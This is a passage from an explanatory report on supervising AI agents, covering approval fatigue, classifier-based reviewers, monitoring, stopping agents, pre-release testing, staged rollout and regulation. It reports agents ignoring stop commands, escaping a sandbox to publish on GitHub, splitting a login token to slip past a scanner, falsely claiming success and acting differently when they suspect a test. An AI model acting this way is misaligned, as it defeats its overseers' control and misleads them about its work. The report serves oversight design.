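People outside the software industry did better in a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Participants supervised an agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping, in which 7 of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested actions. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18, or about 8 seconds each.

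Participants did distinguish between the agent's actions. Thirty of the 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few people would mind. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance it offered to buy, so the 40% is not purely a measure of inattention.

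In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests from agents. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. But 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

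Experience also changes how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

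That is plausible for coding, where a user can often undo a bad change. It is weaker evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). A user who checks closely whether the code works can still miss that the agent has opened a file of passwords.

### Recognising automation bias

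Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. It gets worse when the system is usually right, because checking rarely seems worth the trouble. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also describes anchoring bias, where people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before making their own. X0PA, a recruitment software company, shows recruiters a matching score for each candidate and the reasons for the ranking. The reasons make the ranking easier to check, but a recruiter who reads the score before the CV may find it hard to disagree.

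IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving everything, and very short response times may mean that they are not reading the proposals. A company can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

Override rates and response times aren't enough to judge human review without knowing how often the agent is wrong. Even then, the override rate doesn't show whether an employee rejected the right requests. If 3% of a refund agent's requests are bad, an employee who rejects exactly those has the same override rate as one who rejects 3% at random. Response times mean little unless the company compares them with the length of the request. Eight seconds is enough to consider a £12 purchase but not a hundred lines of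 code. A long response time doesn't prove careful review either, since a reviewer who took twenty minutes may have been away from their desk.

The shop could find out more by planting some bad requests, as Anthropic's vendor did. It might mix 40 of them into three months of ordinary work, with the payment tool set to pay nothing if somebody approves one. An employee who catches 36 is clearly reading the requests, whatever the override rate. If everybody catches only 6, the shop should first check whether the workload is too high, since each person may be receiving 300 requests a day. The shop should tell employees that it runs such tests, but not when. It should not set a target for the override rate, because the easiest way for employees to meet it would be to reject good requests.

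Training reviewers helps if it covers the specific ways the agent fails, such as relying on an outdated policy. Reviewers also need to know the subject. IMDA gives the example of people who use an agent to write software but lack the expertise to judge whether it is sound. Their approval adds very little, even if they spend a long time on the review.

### Letting software do the reviewing

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer features that replace many human approvals with checks by a second model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks risky actions before they run and allows or blocks each one. In OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's isolated workspace (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*).

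Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also collected 52 real cases in which an agent went further than its user wanted, and the classifier let 17% of these through. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

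Auto mode did better on the 1,053 dangerous commands, blocking 89% of them. Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users may choose manual approval for riskier work, so auto mode may not account for all of the difference.

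On this evidence, the classifier is better than a person who clicks through requests, but not necessarily better than one who reviews them carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval. If nobody is there to ask, the session ends.

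### From a log entry to a decision

Unlike approval, which comes before an action, monitoring mostly catches problems afterwards, and it starts with a log. For each action, the shop's log should record the time, the agent's identity, the person it was working for, the tool and its inputs, the result, and anyone who approved it. It should also record the model and instruction versions in use, because an investigator may need to reproduce a mistake. The log does not need customers' addresses, since an order number is usually enough and storing the addresses again would create another copy that could leak.

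IMDA advises companies to give priority to monitoring risky activities, such as payments and changes to databases, and to keep separate logs of the conversation with the user, the tool calls and the model's reasoning. If an agent issues a wrong refund, the company can use these logs to find out whether the customer's email was misleading, the model misread it or the tool used the wrong price. The log of tool calls is the most reliable of the three because ordinary code produces it.

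The next step is an alert, and the simplest kind uses a threshold, such as five refused attempts to open a database within ten minutes. Another kind compares the agent's activity with its own past, so an agent that normally makes 40 refunds a day triggers an alert at 200. Companies can also use a second agent to read the first one's actions and look for inconsistencies. Thresholds are easy to understand and test, but they only catch problems that somebody anticipated. The other methods can catch unanticipated problems, but they raise more false alarms.

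Someone then has to read the alert, and the company should decide beforehand how that person will respond. IMDA suggests that minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should pause the agent until a person has reviewed them. If a failure is catastrophic, the company should shut the agent down and switch to another way of doing the work. To stop something as fast as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, the system has to pause the agent automatically before it acts.

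### A thousand alerts for nine harmful actions

Suppose a large company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, which sounds impressive. But it produces

10 × 90% + 99,990 × 1% ≈ 9 + 1,000 = 1,009 alerts

a day, and only 9 of them are real. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is worth the reader's time, and one harmful action raises no alert at all. If each alert takes three minutes to check, the company needs about 50 hours of work a day, or more than six full-time employees.

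After a few hundred false alarms, those employees will expect the next alert to be false too, and they will nearly always be right. The detector then causes the same problem as too many approval requests.

A detector that needs stronger evidence before flagging an action raises fewer false alarms but usually misses more harmful actions. Auto mode's quick first check wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of real cases of overreach. Adding a slower second check, which re-examines whatever the first one flags, cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. At those rates, the company in the example would get about 8,500 false alarms a day and catch 9 harmful actions with the first check alone. With both checks, it would get about 400 false alarms and catch 8 harmful actions. Most companies would accept that trade unless the extra missed action caused serious harm.

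Ranking alerts by possible damage makes that less likely. Suppose one of the nine real alerts concerns an action that would cost £20,000, and the other eight concern actions that would cost £50 each, or £20,400 in total. The company has time to check 50 alerts a day before the actions go through. If employees pick them at random, they will check about 5% of the alerts and prevent about £1,000 of harm a day on average. Suppose also that only 40 of the 1,009 alerts concern actions that could cost more than £10,000. If employees check those first, they will catch the £20,000 mistake, and any mistakes they miss will cost the company at most £400.

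Ranking an agent's actions by risk should rely on facts that software can read directly from the action, such as the amount, the number of records and whether anyone can undo it. The model's own description of the risk is less trustworthy. Small mistakes stay at the bottom of the list even when there are thousands of them, so the company needs a separate alert for daily totals to catch errors such as a £5 overpayment to every fiftieth customer.

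### Why two checks can miss the same thing

A company with both a reviewer and a monitor might expect almost nothing to get past them. If each misses 10% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only

10% × 10% = 1%

The reviewer and the monitor often miss the same harmful actions. Suppose each misses 10% of them. Of 1,000 harmful actions, the reviewer misses 100. If the monitor misses half of those, 50 get past both checks, five times as many as the company would expect if the mistakes were unrelated. The monitor could still miss only 10% overall if it catches nearly 95% of the actions that the reviewer also catches. Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, so the company has to measure how often the monitor catches what the reviewer misses.

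Anthropic's experiment makes this possible because it tested a person and auto mode on the same 1,053 commands. Anthropic reported the totals and where the two disagreed, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If their mistakes had been unrelated, auto mode and the testers would have missed about 100 of the same commands. They missed 110, which is not a large difference. But the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%, compared with 13.6% of all the commands. The commands that auto mode misses therefore seem to be harder for people too. Adding a person like these testers would reduce auto mode's misses from 11.0% to 10.4%.

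A reviewer and a monitor that both read the agent's summary of its work will both be wrong if the summary is wrong, and two models from the same developer may misread the same sentence. A person may also check less carefully if they know software has already checked. A deployer can make shared mistakes less likely by giving each check different information. Anthropic's classifier sees the agent's actions but not its explanations or the material it has read, so neither the agent's arguments nor hidden instructions in a web page can influence it. A fixed limit in the payment tool is an even better second layer because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

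### Whether people can supervise agents at all

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that most plans for human oversight ask too much of users. While trying to get a job done, they are supposed to check whether the agent is accurate, judge whether each step is safe and foresee its consequences. In practice, they approve request after request and stop paying attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that Anthropic and Perplexity both identify approval fatigue as a core weakness, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit it.

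At the eight seconds per decision in Yan's study, approving 100,000 actions a day would take 222 hours of work, enough to occupy about 28 people full-time. Many of the decisions would also need more than eight seconds.

The usual reply is that people don't need to approve every action, because most could do little damage. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions its models took through customers' own software appeared irreversible. If the same share applied to the 100,000 actions, people would have to review 800 a day. At two minutes each, that would take about 27 hours, which a team of four could manage. However, a model classified the actions individually, and nearly half were in software engineering, so an agent that pays refunds or emails customers would have a much higher share of irreversible actions.

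The refund agent might have these levels of oversight:

| Action | Before it happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No approval | An employee checks a sample each week |
| Refund up to £50 to the original card | No approval | An alert if the daily total is unusual |
| Refund more than £50 | An employee approves it | A manager checks a sample of approvals |
| Pay a different card or account | The payment tool refuses | An alert for every attempt |

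Grading oversight by risk is clearly better than asking about everything, but people don't automatically become more careful when they get fewer approval requests. In another part of Yan's study, 35 participants first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, which postponed the decision. They then saw about 11 approval requests instead of 18, but when asked about actions they hadn't requested, they still approved two-thirds of them.

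Not all of those participants were randomly assigned to that version, and those who chose "never" did not see the requests they would presumably have rejected. Even so, 60% of all unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% when people approved everything individually. This may be because setting the rules made people feel protected. A deployer that reduces the number of approval requests should still test whether people catch the bad ones.

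An organisation can also ask people to review an agent's plan instead of each command. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans it showed them, compared with 3% of individual commands. Many of those rejections were probably about how to write the code rather than about safety, but they show that people do engage with a plan. A plan is easier to understand than a single step late in the task, and reviewers have only one plan to read. Their approval should cover only the steps in the plan, because the agent may meet an obstacle later and try something else.

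If routine work still produces too many approval requests, the permissions are probably wrong. OpenAI's documentation for its reviewing feature, *Auto-review*, advises users to correct the workspace boundary instead of teaching the reviewer to keep approving the same thing. It recommends narrow changes, such as allowing a particular test command but not every Python program. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, similarly let developers run agents in isolated environments where some commands need no approval.

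The objection therefore shows that a person cannot watch everything an agent does. A person may still be able to make a few important decisions well if software reliably identifies them. Identifying them is still difficult when the harm comes from a combination of individually harmless steps.

### Stopping the agent

When a check reveals something serious, somebody must be able to stop the agent immediately. The company should name this person and a deputy, and neither should need a manager's permission. It should also set the rule for stopping an agent in advance, because people who understand an alert may still let the agent continue, as when staff at OpenAI traced the June alert correctly but advised letting the tests continue. Suppose pausing the refund agent for two hours costs the shop £500, and an alert has a 5% chance of being the start of a £50,000 loss. The expected loss from letting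 the agent run is £2,500, so the employee should stop it, and the shop must not blame them when the alert turns out to be false, as it will 19 times out of 20.

A reliable way to stop an agent has to work outside the model, because the agent may ignore a typed instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox and carried on after she told it to stop. The shop should first revoke the agent's credentials, which blocks its access even if nobody can find where it is running. It should then end the agent's program, sub-agents and scheduled tasks, cancel any pending payments, and replace any other credentials the agent could have read.

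Before anyone cleans up, the shop should save the logs and a copy of the machine the agent ran on. If an engineer deletes the machine as a precaution, evidence of what else the agent did may be lost. IMDA advises companies to make sure that nobody can delete records of failures. Terminal 3 logs every step its payroll agent attempts, including blocked ones, in a record that nobody can alter without leaving traces. For most companies, sending the logs to a separate account that the agent cannot access would be a sensible minimum.

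The shop can then restore data from its backups and, if staff still know how, handle refunds by hand while it investigates. IMDA warns that employees may lose basic skills when agents take over their routine work, so a company that relies on people as its fallback has to give them some practice. The company should restart the agent only after finding the cause and closing the route, preferably with fewer permissions than before. OpenAI restarted its tests in July before it had found every route.

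People whose data or money the agent affected need to hear about it early enough to protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card or watching for fraud. In the Medicare case, the Australian government didn't find out for twelve weeks. The first message can be short and incomplete if it explains what the shop knows, what it doesn't know yet and what the customer should do. Under European data protection law, a company normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That leaves little time to work out who should write the notice.

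A company should rehearse all this, ideally at an inconvenient time and with the main person away. The rehearsal can reveal that the deputy has no password for the payment service, or that revoking one token leaves another working. It also tests a number that the company's other calculations may rely on. The €12,000 maximum loss for the payment agent assumed that somebody would stop it within three hours. If the rehearsal takes five, the real maximum is

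€200 × 20 × 5 = €20,000

### Logs as evidence of care or neglect

The records that help a company stop an agent can also decide the outcome of a later claim against the company. IMDA's working group noted that cost, time and trade secrecy can make it impractical to establish the full facts of an incident. A good log reduces this problem for both sides. The shop has strong evidence of reasonable care if its log shows that an alert arrived at 10:04, an employee read it at 10:06 and the agent had lost its access by 10:09. But the customer could use the log as evidence against the shop if it shows that the alert went unread for three weeks.

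Approval records can also undermine a company's account of what happened. A shop may claim that an employee checked every large refund, but if the log shows 4,000 approvals at two seconds each, the employee probably didn't. The log may also show that the employee had no realistic chance of doing better, which makes it harder for the shop to blame the employee and easier to blame whoever designed the job.

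A company without logs can't prove that it was careful, and it will struggle to find a fault before the agent repeats it. Some companies will still be tempted to keep fewer records. Deleting records once a claim is likely is worse. In American federal courts, if a company destroys electronic evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to presume that it was unfavourable.

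## Testing and staged rollout

Logs show how an agent behaves once it is in use, but before then a deployer has to rely on tests. The deployer can also limit the harm from problems the tests miss by gradually giving the agent more users, tasks and permissions.

### What to test before release

IMDA advises companies to test whether an agent completes its tasks, whether it follows company policy and asks for approval when it should, and whether it calls the right tools with the right inputs in the right order. An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a refund agent might get the required approval and then pay £540 instead of £54. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on simulated airline customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach of the rules.

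Testers should look for the result in the order database and the payment service, because the agent's closing message may be wrong. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined five agents on 108 professional tasks and found that all five sometimes claimed success when they had failed. Testers should also check the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

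In several recorded cases, an agent met an obstacle and found a way round it, so tests should include obstacles. For example, the refund tool could return an error, or the manager who approves large refunds could be away. The agent should usually stop and report the problem. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults with a probability of 20% and found that most models coped well. But their measure compares how many tasks an agent completes with and without the faults, so an agent that got past a login error by using somebody else's credential could still be rated as robust. Deployers therefore need to check specifically for workarounds.

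Engineers should test an agent's restrictions by trying to break them directly, because the agent may never try to do so during a test. If refunds are capped at £100, for example, an engineer should send a £101 refund request straight to the payment tool. They should also use an expired token and request an order the agent has no right to see. Ordinary code enforces these limits, so a few well-chosen attempts can be convincing evidence that they work.

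Restrictions that depend partly on a model need more persistent testing. City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company, wanted to know whether its agent would reveal information to employees who weren't authorised to see it. Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, used seven accounts across four business areas to ask increasingly indirect questions, and compared the answers with those given to authorised accounts. In one test, it used an account limited to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. The testers also gave the agent partly correct versions of its own instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest.

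### Why one successful run is not enough

Sediqin and colleagues ran each task five times under identical conditions. Depending on the agent, results changed between pass, partial pass and fail on 18% to 46% of tasks. Only 19 of the 84 recorded passes met all the researchers' checks, which covered stability, honest reporting, whether the agent had really worked out the answer, and whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same result again. A refund agent should do better because these tasks were long and difficult, but the shop can't know that from one run.

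Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking the share of runs that succeed on a task, p, and calculating

(2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures how predictable the agent is, not how often it succeeds. Newer models were considerably more accurate than older ones but only a little more reliable overall, and their consistency remained low. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts has only a 59% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

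Repeating a task reveals intermittent failures, but other failures happen every time. In one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right on all three attempts. The shop therefore needs varied cases as well as repeated ones. It should also vary the wording, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many models still did worse when somebody rephrased an instruction.

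### Keeping tests away from live systems

A test environment should closely resemble the real one, but an agent under test should not be able to affect real customers. One provider separated its development databases from its live ones only after a coding agent deleted live data, as Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENT-RISK*. The shop should give the agent invented customers, a payment service that moves no money and credentials that work only in the test environment. The credentials matter most, because they protect the live systems even if the agent gets out of that environment.

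OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that escaped its isolated environment. The agent was asked to improve the training of a small language model and to post the results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. But the public benchmark it was working on asks participants to submit results on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, the agent spent an hour looking for a weakness in the environment, found one and submitted its work publicly. An environment that has contained earlier models may therefore fail to contain a newer one.

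### What a clean test proves

Suppose an agent fails in a share p of its runs, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the longer formula, and *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies the approximation, known as the rule of three, to tests of agents.

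After 1,000 test runs without a failure, an agent's failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At 10,000 runs a day, that would mean up to 30 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the test can't show that. The company would need 30,000 clean runs to lower the upper bound to one failure a day. If one of the first 1,000 runs failed, the upper bound would instead be about 0.47%, or 47 failures a day.

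The runs have to be independent for this to work. Ten attempts at each of 100 complaints are not 1,000 independent runs, because an agent that mishandles one complaint may do so all ten times. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a similar point about AI developers' published results, and adds that a failure rate of "0%" means little without the number of trials.

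A company can also fool itself by testing until it gets the result it wants. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.3% has a 5% chance of passing a 1,000-run test without a failure. If the company makes ten small changes, none of which helps, and tests after each one, there is a 40% chance that at least one version passes.

Testers may also know how often an agent fails without knowing all the ways it can fail. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance that the next run will fail in a way nobody has yet seen. They build on a 1950s method that can also estimate the chance that the next animal in a survey belongs to a new species. The simplest version divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 1,000 test runs produce six kinds of failure, and four of those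 appeared only once, the chance of a new kind on the next run is about 0.4%. The paper's own method gives an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so a company can keep testing until the bound is low enough. The method treats all kinds of failure equally, so a low bound is less reassuring if an unseen failure could be as serious as deleting a database.

### Why real use can be worse than the test

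A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs has a 1% chance of appearing in a 1,000-run test, but at 10,000 runs a day it would happen about every ten days. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that, below a certain rate of harm, finding no harm in a test of feasible size is not informative evidence of safety. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to cause bad behaviour and extrapolates from the highest estimates. This could help with the difference in scale between testing and deployment, but the forecast still depends on the test queries resembling future ones. For the most serious failures, a hard limit on the agent's permissions is a better safeguard than testing or forecasting.

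Conditions also change after a test. A shop might test its agent on complaints from March and launch it in December, when customers return gifts that someone else ordered. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well past use predicts future misbehaviour. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Among misbehaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, this method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

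Its estimates of the rates themselves were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, they were no better on average than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's. One form of cheating occurred in 35.2 cases per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted rate of 1.7. Most of the largest errors seem to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how tools worked. Agents depend on tools much more than chatbots do, so the estimates may be less accurate for them.

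An agent may also behave differently in a test because something suggests that it is being tested. Researchers call recognising this evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues reported that models distinguishing tests from real use became more common during 2025. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found an internal distinction between the two in every model it studied. A model can make that distinction without mentioning it, so searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested may miss it.

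It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what agents do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. But the difference may arise only because the model was more suspicious in certain tasks, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one episode, the model wrote that it was probably in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse, then went ahead with the hazardous task.

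If knowing it is being tested makes an agent more careful, extra test runs will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves in tests. Replaying real cases is a partial remedy, because Williams and colleagues found that their simulated conversations prompted about as much suspicion as real ones. The deployer also needs to compare its test results with what happens after launch, which is easier if the launch is gradual.

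### A rollout in stages

The table shows how a shop might introduce its refund agent. The figures are examples, and the shop should set its own before each stage begins, so that the results don't influence them.

| Stage | What the shop measures | What permits the next stage | What forces a return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay: the agent handles 1,000 old complaints in an isolated copy | Wrong refunds, attempts to exceed its permissions, changes between runs | Fewer errors than employees made, and every restriction holds | A restriction fails, so the shop repairs it and starts again |
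| Suggestions only: the agent reads new complaints and drafts a decision | Disagreements with employees who decide before seeing the draft | Fewer than 1% of drafts contain a serious error over a month | A new kind of serious error |
| Action with approval: the agent requests each refund and an employee approves it | Errors in the requests, including those that employees miss | 3,000 carefully checked requests without a serious error | A serious error, or employees stop catching planted mistakes |
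| Limited autonomy: the agent pays up to £50 for 5% of customers | Errors in a random sample, complaints, total losses, time taken to stop the agent | No serious error in the sample, and a successful rehearsal of stopping it | An unexplained action, or losses above a set amount |
| Wider use: more customers, then higher limits | The same, compared with results from the previous stage | Each increase needs its own decision | The same, or a significant change to the agent |

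Each stage tests something different. Testing on old complaints is safe, but it can't show how a customer would have replied to the agent's message. Having the agent draft responses to new complaints shows how it handles current cases. In the approval stage, the agent also takes real actions, but a person approves each one first. Only autonomous use shows what happens when nobody is checking each step.

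The return conditions have to take effect automatically. If the payment tool cuts the agent's limit to zero when losses pass £500 in a day, the shop doesn't depend on a manager admitting that the launch was a mistake. For the same reason, nobody whose bonus depends on the launch date should approve the next stage.

### How GovTech and OpenAI staged their agents

Singapore's GovTech began using two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, in October 2025, and added Claude Code in April 2026. It had first tested for common failures and attacks. According to IMDA, in the first phase GovTech limited the agents to its own employees, whom it could train, and to non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting an agent to outside tools.

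During that phase, GovTech prepared central logging and a controlled way to connect agents to approved MCP tools, and had people test the new safeguards by attacking them. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA described it in spring 2026. It would extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, then to vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers would get the approved tools first, beginning with the design program Figma.

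GovTech therefore widened access by users, tools and the systems an agent can reach, three dimensions that IMDA recommends to everyone. It also used what it learned in the first phase to simplify the arrangement for MCP tools, which had required complicated software on each developer's machine. But IMDA's account gives no error rate that permitted the second phase and no event that would have reversed it. The case shows that a large organisation can stage a rollout, but it does not show that staging prevented any harm.

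OpenAI had to go back a stage during a limited internal rollout of a model built to work for long periods. The agent that published its work on GitHub was part of this rollout. In another task, a scanner blocked the agent from using a login token, so it split the token into two pieces and reassembled them later. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to keep track of its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access.

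This is how staging should work, though OpenAI is describing its own success. On 20 July, it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. That same day, it found evidence that other tests had probably led to the attack on Hugging Face. A good record in one setting doesn't carry over to every other setting in the same company.

### When the agent changes

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. If the vendor replaces the model, the shop's earlier result no longer covers the agent it is running. Zhao and colleagues examined how much a company can learn about such a change from its existing logs. When they reran 99 logged episodes, the same model with the same settings reproduced all of them. A new model reproduced none, so the old logs were not enough to determine how risky it was.

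Logs are more useful for some other changes. If a new rule stops the agent at a certain point, the company can often work out from the log which harms the rule would have prevented, provided the log records when each harm occurred. But if the rule refuses an action and lets the agent try again, no log shows what the agent would try next. Zhao and colleagues couldn't decide from 7,200 logged episodes whether to accept either of two such rules. They then restored saved copies of the test machine and reran only the episodes that each rule would have interrupted. Based on the reruns, they accepted one rule and rejected the other, and live trials led to the same decisions. The reruns needed about half the agent activity that a live test would have needed.

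The method assumes that nothing else changes. When Zhao and colleagues told the agent about a new rule, it abandoned tasks more often than predicted from the logs. A company that adds a restriction and also mentions it in the agent's instructions has therefore made two changes. The experiments used fairly small models in test environments, but this probably applies more widely.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what triggers a review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement. A refinement to the instructions might need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy would need a full one. That is reasonable as long as a light review still includes running the tests, because rewording alone can change how well a model performs.

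The shop should keep a standard set of test cases, add every past incident to it and run it after each change. It should ask its vendor for a fixed model version and notice of any replacement. It should also change one thing at a time and keep the old version ready in case it needs to switch back. When comparing versions, the shop should run both on the same cases and examine those where only one failed. If the old version fails in 5 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 10 of a different 1,000, the difference could easily be chance. A new email template might need only an afternoon back in the replay stage, while a new model should repeat both the replay and approval stages.

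### Whether the delay is worth it

Suppose the shop handles 300 refunds a day and an employee needs two minutes to approve each one. That is ten hours of work, or £200 a day at £20 an hour. After ten days without an error, the shop has spent £2,000 and can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, or 0.3 errors a day. If an error costs £50, ending approval now would cost the shop at most about £15 a day, so continuing it would waste money. If an error costs £5,000, the same rate could mean losses of £1,500 a day, and approval is still worth paying for. Another ten days without an error would only halve the upper limit on the error rate.

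Delay also has drawbacks that are easier to overlook. Customers wait longer for refunds, and employees continue to make mistakes that the agent might have avoided. After a six-month rollout, the organisation may also approve a model that the vendor is about to withdraw.

A small rollout limits the number of people an agent can harm at first, but it may not reveal a problem before the company expands. If an agent that will eventually do 10,000 runs a day starts with 5% of them, it does 3,500 in the first week. A failure that happens once in 10,000 runs has about a 30% chance of appearing in that time. The company would probably see no such failure, expand, and then have about one a day.

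There is no direct evidence that staging reduces incidents with agents. Neither GovTech nor OpenAI had a comparison group that launched all at once. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot, but they take the idea from industries such as aviation and have not tested whether it prevents accidents. Much of the practice comes from software engineering, where companies release an update to a few users first and withdraw it if it causes errors. That works well for visible errors, such as an app crashing. An agent that refunds the wrong customer produces no error message, so a staged rollout of agents depends much more on somebody checking the results.

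## Rules, audits and standards that apply before any harm

A company can skip the separate backups, the planted test requests and the slow rollout, and outsiders probably won't notice until something goes wrong. If the company couldn't pay for the damage, or nobody would trace the damage to it, skipping them may be its cheapest option. A government can require precautions in advance and check that companies take them, as it does with fire exits.

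### When rules work better than lawsuits

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands its own risks best. A safety rule requires precautions even if the company is too poor to pay damages or no victim would sue. Courts are often cheaper than regulators because they examine only companies that may have caused harm, while a regulator has to check the careful ones too. For example, inspecting 10,000 companies at £2,000 each would cost £20 million, whereas fifty lawsuits at £100,000 each would cost £5 million.

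The table applies the four points to a bank's customer-service agent and to an agent that a small security firm uses to look for weaknesses in its clients' networks.

| | Bank's customer-service agent | Security firm's hacking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | Mostly the bank, which knows its accounts and the agent's permissions | The firm knows its own settings, but the developer and government cyber agencies know more about what the model can do |
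| Could the company pay? | Almost certainly | Not if the agent shuts down a hospital or a widely used online service |
| Could it escape a lawsuit? | Rarely for a large loss, because the customer knows which bank it was; often for a £5 error | Quite possibly, because the victim may never learn whose agent it was |
| What does each system cost? | Lawsuits cost too much for small errors, and supervisors already inspect banks | Few firms need such an agent, so inspecting them all is affordable |

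Liability should therefore work fairly well for the bank's large mistakes, while the bank's supervisor is better placed to catch thousands of small ones. The case for rules is much stronger for the hacking agent. Shavell likewise concludes that governments should directly constrain activities that pose serious hazards to health or the environment.

But a licence for agents meant for hacking would not cover ordinary agents that turn out to be able to hack. The OpenAI agent that tried to break through the software store in May, for example, had been asked to complete a spreadsheet.

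### Why rules and liability can work together

A regulator rarely knows enough about each company to write a separate rule for it. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) therefore assumes that every company must meet the same standard. It also assumes that companies know how much harm they could do, but that some escape lawsuits or can't pay in full.

Suppose a company that spends £x a year on precautions has a 1,000/x chance of an accident, so spending £10,000 leaves a 10% chance. If an accident would do £H of harm, the best amount to spend is

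x = √(1,000 × H)

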